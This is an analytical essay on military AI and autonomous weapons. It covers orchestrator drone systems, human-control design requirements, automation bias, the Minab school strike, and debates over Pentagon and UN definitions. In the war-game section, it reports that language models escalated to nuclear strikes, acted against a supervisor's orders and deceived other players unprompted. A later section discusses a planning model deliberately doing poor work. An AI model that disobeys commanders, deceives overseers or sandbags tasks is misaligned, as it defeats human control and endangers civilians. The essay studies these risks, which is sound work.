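A general-purpose model can also be too slow to steer a drone. A model with ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, takes up 5 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte. An ordinary model has to read nearly all of its parameters from memory for each fragment of text it produces. If the drone's computer can read 100 gigabytes a second, the model produces at most 20 fragments a second, so a 60-fragment decision takes at least three seconds. The drone flies 60 metres in three seconds. The model could decide which road to search next, but a faster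 narrow program would have to steer.

Scout AI, an American start-up, has demonstrated a layered system of AI models. In a test described by TechSpot, citing Wired, someone entered a command phrase and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. It passed tasks to models of around 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones, which sent commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck without further human intervention.

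The test shows that the layers can work together on a prepared range. It provides little evidence of how the system would handle jamming, decoys or civilians, and Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year before deployment. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who wrote about the dangers of fast autonomous weapons, told Wired that the United States needs to try such systems to stay competitive, but he also said that it is difficult to verify that the models are reliable and secure.

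These arrangements fit awkwardly into the Pentagon's three categories. Just Security suggests that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon. Suppose an officer orders an orchestrator model to clear a road of enemy trucks, and the model picks six trucks and sends the position of each to a different drone. Each drone attacks only the target it received, much as a guided missile does, but no operator selected the trucks. It is sensible to treat the orchestrator and drones together as an autonomous weapon system, and it would help if the revised directive made that explicit.

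### Prediction and judgement

Many scholars doubt that better AI would make commanders less necessary. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what an object is or where it will go next, and judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

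Suppose a model predicts that an immediate strike on the convoy beside the hospital has a 95 percent chance of stopping the shells and will probably kill four civilians, while waiting has a 75 percent chance and will probably kill none. Better prediction could make these numbers more accurate, but it couldn't determine whether a 20-point higher chance of success is worth four lives.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can replace people where data are plentiful and someone can state the judgement beforehand, which they expect mostly in logistics and administration. They expect targeting errors where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and they expect people and machines to work together where the data are good but the judgement is hard, as in intelligence work. Strategy and command usually have poor data and hard judgements, so they suit people better than machines. An opponent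 in war will also change the problem once a machine gets good at solving it. For example, if a model identifies hospitals by their ambulances, the enemy can park an ambulance beside its ammunition.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They reason from economics that as AI makes prediction easier, armies will need more of the judgement that goes with it, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. They expect even junior troops to need more judgement. The orchestrator would be a good example, since any soldier with a headset might direct a fleet that once needed a trained pilot for every drone.

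Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from many past cases, while command requires abduction, which looks for the best explanation of the facts at hand. For example, an officer reasons abductively when they see ambulances and stretchers outside a school and conclude that it is now a hospital. Hunter and Bowen think that one kind of reasoning cannot replace the other, and that more data and computing power will therefore not give machine learning the reasoning that command requires.

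The claim that computers cannot perform abduction has not held up well. Hunter and Bowen were writing about machine learning as narrow AI, but general-purpose models now routinely find the causes of unusual program crashes, which requires forming explanations and checking them against the evidence. Whether or not the process inside these models counts as abduction, it often produces the same explanation that abduction would have.

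A narrower version of their objection still holds. A programmer can test an explanation of a fault by running the program again, but a commander often can't check an explanation before acting, and the enemy may have planted the clues. A model's success at finding software faults is therefore only weak evidence that it can detect deception in war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument holds up better, but it needs a correction. They allow for judgements that people state in advance and judgements that people make at the time. A general-purpose model adds a third possibility, because it can infer from a broad statement of purpose how the commander would probably weigh a new case. This might work well for routine choices, but the model is then predicting the commander's judgement, and that prediction can also be wrong. If the model has no information about how the commander would weigh shells against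 patients, its answer will reflect priorities from its training that the commander may not know about.

### Language models in war games

War games offer some evidence of how models weigh outcomes when they haven't been told how to weigh them. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. The models chose among actions ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model generated the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the study's design and results.

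All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally escalated to violent or nuclear actions.

How much these rare choices matter depends on the model's job. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear strike in one run out of 200. A headquarters that runs 1,000 planning sessions should expect about five such recommendations, which staff officers would presumably reject. If the model controlled the weapons, a single such choice would be enough to launch a strike.

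In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. Fujimoto and Benz report that the models still took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being instructed to. More reasoning did not solve the problem, and in some cases models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

In early 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, published a more elaborate experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, but rarely launched full-scale nuclear attacks. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They also reasoned about what their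 opponents believed and tried to deceive them.

These results are a problem for both sides of the argument about judgement. The models did much of what sceptics thought machines couldn't do, such as anticipating an opponent's beliefs, but they still used nuclear weapons. Skill at strategic reasoning evidently doesn't come with a human reluctance to use them.

The 95 percent figure does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. Payne built the games around nuclear confrontation, no lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the games as fiction. Human players also do things in games that they would not do in office. A better test for military use would give officers and models the same scenarios and instructions, and check whether the models' choices changed when a commander explicitly ruled out escalation. Newer models may also behave better or worse than these three.

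### Why generality can weaken obedience

A model that interprets its situation can misinterpret it and act on the error. The Harpy loitering munition can't be wrong about its mission's purpose because it has no representation of that purpose.

A general-purpose model might mistake a real operation for an exercise, because forces would train and test it mostly in simulated battles. It might then treat the people in a town as part of the exercise. A narrow drone with a boundary on its map would at least apply that boundary in both exercises and real operations.

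A general-purpose model may also act against a clear order, as in the simulated nuclear strikes that Xu and colleagues recorded. A drone with narrow software can lose its link or miscalculate its position, but it cannot put another goal ahead of its instructions.

In the same simulations, models produced deceptive output that nobody had asked for, so a commander can't assume that a model's reports will show when it has departed from an order.

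For a commander, a planning agent that quietly does a poor job would be worse than one that openly refuses. A commander can respond to a refusal by sending something else, but may not discover poor planning until the attack fails. Soldiers have always been able to do a poor job deliberately too, but armies have long experience of noticing it. Testers could look for the problem in a model by giving it the same planning task with different stated purposes and comparing the results, a test that a torpedo doesn't need.

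### The dispute over Claude

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over whether general-purpose AI models were ready for autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was already supplying the Pentagon's classified networks but refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. The two sides also disagreed about mass surveillance of Americans.

According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models and convincing tests could resolve the concern about reliability, but the objection to removing human control would still apply to a model that never made a mistake.

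The Pentagon held that the government should decide, within the law, how to use what it buys. The January memo calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. The argument for this position is serious, since a missile manufacturer doesn't get to approve targets, and elected governments answer to voters and courts in a way that companies don't. A commander also can't plan around a tool whose supplier might forbid a use during a war.

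Anthropic's best reply is that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a job it believes the product can't do safely. A promise to use the product lawfully doesn't settle whether it can do the job safely. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and the Pentagon can change that directive, so a contract for any lawful use could include the weapons Anthropic considered premature. Neither side has published test results showing how reliably Claude could choose targets.

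Anthropic was willing to do some work on armed drones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that the company entered a $100 million drone swarm contest during its negotiations with the Pentagon. The entry is consistent with Anthropic's stated position if the model relays a person's orders, but harder to reconcile with it if the model picks the targets.

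On 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from doing business with Anthropic. The company sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while it considered the case. In late June Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks.

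## Human control as a design requirement

Anthropic wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, and Pentagon officials say that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Neither statement is specific enough for an engineer to build from. An operator who has four minutes, live video and a working abort button is in the loop, but so is one who has five seconds and a symbol on a map, and doesn't know how old the information is.

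*Human control* is the knowledge, time and means that let people determine and limit what a weapon does. Planners can make each a requirement, as they would a drone's range.

### What to specify

For an invented strike drone, the requirements might look like this:

| Question | Possible requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What must the operator know? | The screen shows the target, the drone's position and the age of both pieces of information | Freeze the data and count how many operators notice within ten seconds |
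| How long does the operator have? | At least 30 seconds between the alert and the last moment to prevent an attack | Time it with the full number of drones in the air |
| What can the operator change? | The search area, target types and end time, during flight | Change each one in mid-mission and see whether the drone complies |
| Can the operator stop it? | The drone breaks off within two seconds of the order and starts no new attack if it loses the link | Send the order at each stage of an attack, then jam the link |

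The specification should state the latest point at which an abort order can still stop an attack. A drone that dives at 50 metres per second and needs two seconds to break off must receive the order at least 100 metres from the target. If the operator takes one second to react and the signal takes another second to arrive, the operator must notice a reason to abort, such as a child beside the target, while the drone is still at least 200 metres away.

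The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons covers some of the knowledge an operator needs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the weapon's controls and displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and that training must teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that troops must also recognise when they shouldn't hand a decision to a machine.

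### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Having a human in the loop usually means that a person must approve each strike. The operator can take account of what is happening at that moment, but needs a working link to the weapon and enough time to decide. If the operator is busy or the link fails, the weapon doesn't attack.

A supervisor, or human on the loop, watches a weapon that attacks unless the supervisor stops it. Phalanx works this way in its automatic mode. The supervisor may have the same screen and training as someone who approves strikes, but the attack goes ahead if the supervisor is too busy to stop it.

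People can also set limits beforehand and then let the weapon operate unsupervised, as Harpy's users do. This gives them time to think, but they can't respond to anything that happens later. *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019), a paper by a US Air Force lawyer, notes that Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours outside any operator's control.

One weapon can combine several forms of human control. For example, a drone might attack armoured vehicles freely on an open road but wait for approval within 500 metres of a building.

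A weapon's label doesn't always match how much control humans have over it. Cook points out that Human Rights Watch counts some supervised weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision is too limited to matter. This classification is sensible, and a simple calculation shows how supervision can become that limited.

### One operator and 20 drones

Suppose one operator oversees 20 drones that search for enemy vehicles, and artillery fires at what they find. Each drone presents a target every five minutes, or 300 seconds, so the operator gets a new target every 15 seconds (300 ÷ 20). If checking a target properly takes 30 seconds, the operator can handle only ten drones (300 ÷ 30).

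In practice even ten is too many, because targets don't arrive at regular intervals. Three drones may find the same convoy at once, and the operator can't save up the quiet minutes before it. If targets arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a target waits before the operator starts to look at it:

waiting time = check time × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

The load is the share of the operator's time spent on checks. With five drones, the load is 50 percent and the average wait is 15 seconds. With eight, the load is 80 percent and the average wait is a minute, long enough for a truck at 40 kilometres an hour to travel almost 700 metres, perhaps into a village. With ten, the queue keeps growing.

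With all 20 drones, 240 targets arrive in an hour and the operator can properly check 120. The form of control determines what happens to the other 120. The table below assumes that 12 of the 240 targets are wrong, that a 30-second check catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and a 15-second check catches half, and that the operator never rejects a real target. These rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Correct targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked |
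|---|---|---|
| Approval after 30 seconds; unchecked targets dropped | 114 | 0.6 |
| Approval after 15 seconds | 228 | 6 |
| Supervision, with 30-second checks of half the targets | 228 | 6.6 |
| Limits set beforehand, nobody watching | 228 | 12 |

Hurried approval is almost as bad as supervising only half the attacks, even though a person formally approves every one. Proper approval is far safer for civilians but forgoes half the attacks on real targets, so a commander in a hard fight will be tempted to shorten the checks.

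Armies want autonomous software largely so that they need fewer people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a strike by one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. Four operators with five drones each could check everything properly, but a force that wants one person to run all 20 should test that ratio with realistic numbers of targets and treat the maximum number of drones per operator as a safety limit.

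### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States doesn't prescribe one of these arrangements. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. People must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand.

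Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, explained in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* in 2025 that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and that its drafters left those words out deliberately. It requires an informed human decision before the use of force, which is different from approving each strike.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile in a battle where communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which nobody can then call back. The missile switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks. Horowitz sees the same two human judgements here as in the launch of a radar-guided missile today, with a smarter seeker as the main difference.

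The comparison is persuasive for a missile that searches a small patch of sky for a few seconds, since whoever launches it has a good idea of what is there. It is less persuasive for Horowitz's harder case, a later version of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft with authority to hunt enemy bombers across a war zone, because the people who launch a weapon know less about what it will find the longer and more widely it searches.

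Even officials misstate the directive. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one says the Pentagon maintains in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop. If officials mean this as a promise about current practice, it has some value, but they could drop the practice without changing the directive.

A flexible standard makes sense because the strict rules needed for bombing a city would stop Phalanx from defending a ship. But according to Just Security, "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition, which makes it hard to prove that any weapon falls short. The standard can constrain a design only once a program specifies times, distances and numbers of drones.

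Allies use similar phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Australia hasn't published its own wording. According to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice work to whatever standard an ally has built into the targeting software.

### Control or command

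Campaigners generally want *meaningful human control*, a stronger standard under which people keep real influence over what a weapon attacks. People disagree about what counts as "meaningful", just as they do about "appropriate". Cook favours making the standard a legal requirement but considers it useless, and possibly harmful, without a fuller definition. Cook proposes judging each weapon by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are easy to write into a specification, as the limits on Harpy's search show, but discernment, in the ordinary sense of telling one thing from another, is much harder to measure.

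In 2026 Hepworth and colleagues proposed replacing meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*. Australian doctrine treats control as authority over part of what subordinates do, while command also involves responsibility, accountability and leadership. Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They think that as robots become more capable, people should direct them more as a commander directs subordinates, by stating the intent, deciding how much risk to accept and defining the result.

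Nobody can micromanage 20 drones, but people can control a weapon without steering it, for example by confining a Harpy loitering munition to one area for one hour. Command also depends on subordinates who understand the commander's intent, which current weapons do poorly. And a commander can be fully responsible and accountable for a drone that nobody can watch or stop. An army that replaced the term "control" with "command" would still have to specify what the commander knows, how much time the commander has, and what the commander can change or stop.

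### When people trust the machine too much

Human approval adds little if the person accepts whatever the machine proposes. Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*, and it probably contributed to a 2003 incident in which a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to automation bias in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with help from either a person or an AI, and varied how competent the helper was supposed to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

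This suggests that operators who take a short introductory course could end up trusting AI more than those who take none. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of which people over-rely on AI than of how often trained soldiers do.

The best-known military case is Lavender, Israeli software that helped identify people in Gaza as possible targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army relied heavily on target lists produced with AI. According to The Cove, staff reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equal to a human analyst's work. The Israeli military calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It says its systems help analysts rather than replace them, and it calls the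 reported figures baseless.

Those figures include a list of 37,000 people and an error rate of 10 percent, which would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed. The Cove argues that an army needs a clear approval procedure even if the true numbers are ten times smaller. That is true, but the harm would be much smaller, because if both figures were ten times smaller, 37 people would be wrongly listed.

If the reports are accurate, the army chose to take only 20 seconds over each name, unlike a ship's crew with a missile on the way, which has to act quickly. At that pace, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Taking 30 minutes over each name would require 18,500 hours, or roughly nine people working full time for a year, and an army at war could find that many. Some checks have to wait until just before a strike, when the target's surroundings are known, but the decision to put someone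 on the list can be made earlier.

The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, with 30 of those seconds going to the legal officer. It suggests drills in which the operator reads out the model's confidence and the source of its data, a second officer reviews riskier strikes, and the legal officer works through five questions. That allows six seconds per question, enough to notice that an answer is missing but not to find it. The most useful question is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, since a second officer looking at the same screen can easily make the same mistake.

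### Maven and the Minab school

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, ranks the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Drafting the justifications this way invites over-reliance, because reviewers may read an argument for the strike before looking at the evidence.

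The number of strikes in a day isn't enough to judge whether the targets were adequately checked. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff could have prepared many of the targets before the war.

One strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people. According to later reports, 123 children were killed. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its compound. A wall separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website.

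The cause is disputed, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had given Maven old data. Officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg agreed about the data but also blamed heavy reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's report, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff and to the order for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

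An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the warning went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so it never reached the people who prepared the strike.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which the United States denies.

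Much of this is compatible, since Maven may have worked exactly as designed while staff relied on it for a check that it didn't perform. If so, the operators lacked essential knowledge about their own system. A requirement could have dealt with that by listing which checks the software makes and which people must make. It could also have required the system to show when someone last confirmed each site's use, and to hold back any target with an old date until a person had looked at a recent image. Satellite images of the school showed a playground and separate entrances, so a brief look might have been enough to identify it.

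Better software may help too. Bloomberg's source said Palantir built tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to compare data from several platforms to corroborate it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But if several systems copy the same outdated record, their agreement doesn't show that the record is correct.

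Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says humans kept final authority over what to attack. If that was true at Minab, human approval did not prevent the strike on the school.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it contains no instruction to keep or drop "appropriate levels of human judgment".

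The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. The definition doesn't address how much time people have to do this, so the operator of the 20 drones could technically meet it while falling further behind every minute. The memorandum's definition of robustness is more demanding because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, where narrow systems tend to fail.

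The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The latest public version is still from January 2023. By law, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so Congress could learn of a new text before the public does.

CSIS wants the new version to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. This would clearly cover an orchestrator that picks targets for a group of drones, but it probably wouldn't have covered Maven at Minab if people approved the strikes.

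A Senate draft of this year's defense bill would go further in that direction by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reports that the draft doesn't specify what that judgment involves. Senator Ruben Gallego fears that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz is less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to put the human role in law.

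Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said he can imagine AI determining what to hit, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). A directive could make that confidence easier to test by requiring every program to state how many weapons one person may oversee and the minimum time that person has for each target.

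## Capability thresholds in the regulation of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive alone, but governments that want an international rule first have to agree on which weapons it would cover. They have discussed this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

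A government that wants to keep its autonomous weapons can oppose a ban, or it can support one that defines the banned weapons so that it owns none of them. Two examples show how much depends on the definition. One is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts radars, and the other is a hypothetical swarm of 12 drones that searches a valley for enemy vehicles. The drones share what they detect and change their target profile in flight, so after detecting several trucks of one model delivering shells, they start to attack any truck of that model. An operator can recall them by radio.

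### Definitions that almost no weapon meets

Harpy falls outside Britain's 2017 definition, which required a system to understand higher-level intent. The swarm probably falls outside it too, because it has learned which trucks carry shells but has no representation of why the commander wants to stop them. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the British ministry chose this test for political reasons, and they argue that a definition shouldn't guarantee that no existing weapon meets it. Britain loosened the wording in 2022 but repeated that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any.

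In 2018 Germany told the Geneva talks that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was an indispensable part of autonomy. The swarm learns, so it meets one of these two conditions. But there is no agreed way to detect self-awareness in a machine, so a state could call almost any weapon it built non-autonomous, and nobody could prove otherwise.

China went further in 2018 by listing five characteristics of a fully autonomous weapon. It is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, Harpy is exempt because it doesn't learn, and the swarm is exempt because an operator can recall it. Military commanders would probably not want a weapon that met the whole list, and existing law already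 forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. China also said that year that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Under this definition, such a ban would have restricted China very little.

High thresholds also exempt some weapons whose limited capabilities make them dangerous. A sentry gun that fires at anything warm threatens civilians because it cannot distinguish them from combatants. A rule that applied only to highly intelligent machines would not cover that gun, but it would restrict a machine that could recognise a new hospital.

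Some scholars' definitions are less demanding than they first appear. Under a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, a weapon only has to change its internal states in pursuit of a goal, which Harpy arguably does when it switches from searching to attacking. Lundgren and Wood criticise this definition partly because they think it makes learning in the field a part of autonomy, but it includes the ability to change its own rules only as something a weapon "may" have.

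### Definitions based on selecting and engaging targets

The Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all define autonomous weapons by whether they select and engage targets without human intervention. These definitions don't require understanding, so Harpy and the swarm both qualify. Such definitions are also much easier to check than ones based on understanding, since a tester can launch a weapon without specifying a target and see whether it attacks one.

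The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Lundgren and Wood point out that a propaganda chatbot could count, because it selects people online and engages them in conversation. A bigger problem is that a ban on every weapon in the category would prohibit the Phalanx gun and the systems that stop rockets before they hit a tank, which few armed forces would accept.

Negotiators have to settle the definition of an autonomous weapon and the rule together, because a total ban is realistic only for a narrow class of weapons. A broad definition can work if most of the weapons it covers are limited rather than banned. Many governments in Geneva favour this combination of bans and limits, which they call a two-tier approach.

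The word "select" is also ambiguous. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the operator usually chooses a category of target and the machine finds an example of it. If selection includes choosing the category, then people helped select the radar that Harpy attacks, and a government could argue that Harpy doesn't select targets without human intervention. If selection means only finding the individual radar, Harpy meets the definition, but the definition ignores the human choice of category. Sari wants negotiators to focus on how the operator and the machine divide the work.

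Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object the weapon will strike. Harpy's crew doesn't know at launch which radar the weapon will strike, so on Sari's view they can't complete the verification before launch. The Red Cross, by contrast, suggests that they must complete it before launch.

### Paragraph 25 of the 2026 expert report

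On 4 September 2026, the CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a report with elements of a possible future instrument. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

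The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the wording hours before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and a system's intended purpose and main function don't matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. An army therefore can't exempt a drone by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft that sometimes defends itself.

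The reference to loss of life was a compromise. Israel and Greece wanted the text to mention lethal force, while Belgium feared that this would exclude weapons that aren't inherently lethal. The adopted wording covers Harpy, because an attack on a radar can kill its crew, and excludes the propaganda chatbot. Lundgren and Wood still find it far too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people on the ground. That breadth does little harm while the attached rules are mild, but it would be a serious problem if states later used the paragraph for a ban.

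#### When people have chosen the target

Paragraph 25 exempts a system when the people who plan or carry out an attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch said that a particular formation counts as a group, but a category within which the system picks its own targets does not. The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in a similar way.

In the debate of 1 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway gave examples of what counts as a group. It counted a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road, because the tanks are together in space and time, but not three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator has identified each of them. On this reading, a tank formation that scattered before the drones arrived would probably stop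 being a group, and drones that then searched for its tanks would no longer be exempt.

Brazil, Britain, Norway and several others wanted the exemption to depend on the circumstances of the engagement as well as on a human choosing the target. For example, a drone might be given a picture of one enemy commander and a week to find him. People have chosen the target, but they don't know whether the drone will find him in a bunker or at a wedding. Israel objected to a similar proposal about the moment of engagement, arguing that a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China objected that armies have used target-triggered weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons can't know the moment of engagement beforehand.

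Brazil seems to have the better argument, because in the commander's case nearly everything that determines the harm to civilians happens after people choose the target. But the understanding recorded by in den Bosch before the adoption covers who determined the group, but not when and where the attack takes place.

The exemption also fits poorly with the emphasis on capability, because it depends on how a drone is used. The same drone is exempt when an operator sends it to attack a particular tank but covered when the operator sends it to search for tanks. An inspector can determine a drone's capabilities by examining it, but would need the mission records to determine whether the operator chose the target.

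#### Sari's criticisms

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, meaning those the weapon needs to work. A missile battery may use data from a military weather station, for example, but it can fire without them, so those drafts did not count the station as part of the weapon. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. According to In den Bosch, it conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a program elsewhere may identify it and a third machine may attack it. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon.

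The word "capable" widens the description further. A surveillance satellite might count as a component merely because its images could feed into an autonomous attack, and governments might then have to give it the same legal review as weapons. Sari doesn't think this is necessarily wrong but finds it unclear whether anyone intended it.

The looser wording has a large advantage because it covers an orchestrator model that picks targets for separate drones, which a definition limited to individual machines would miss. Governments could keep this advantage and still leave out the weather station, for instance by excluding any component whose removal would not change what the weapon attacks.

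The table applies each definition to the two weapons.

| Definition | Harpy | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017: understands higher-level intent | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Germany, 2018: learns and develops self-awareness | Exempt | Exempt, because it only learns |
| China, 2018: all five characteristics | Exempt, because it doesn't learn | Exempt, because an operator can recall it |
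| Pentagon: selects and engages without further operator action | Covered | Covered |
| Expert group, 2026: capable of doing so with loss of life | Covered | Covered |

China and Germany both joined the consensus on a description that covers far more weapons than their own did in 2018.

### Limits on endurance, obedience and adaptation

The GGE on LAWS's earlier draft, the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, listed measures that states should take to ensure human judgement and control. Most of these measures limit a particular capability, and the draft set no threshold of intelligence.

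| Measure in the 2025 draft | Capability it limits | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict how long and over what area the weapon operates | Endurance | The chair kept a clause on limiting the scale of the operation |
| Restrict the number of engagements | Endurance | The chair deleted it from the text on 1 September |
| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction or self-deactivation | Obedience | Not among the deletions reported from the last night |
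| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | Adaptation | Still in the text, reworded, hours before the adoption |
| Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects | Endurance and choice of target | Gone before the final session began |

The following week, in den Bosch presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report still requires control and human judgement and includes measures for exercising them.

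Limits on time and area keep a weapon in the setting that its users judged before launch. A limit on engagements restricts the damage if that judgement was wrong. For example, the ten sentry guns that mistake water pipes for rocket launchers are expected to fire wrongly 60 times in a month. If each gun had to stop after one engagement until a person had checked what it hit, the guns could fire wrongly at most ten times before the first checks.

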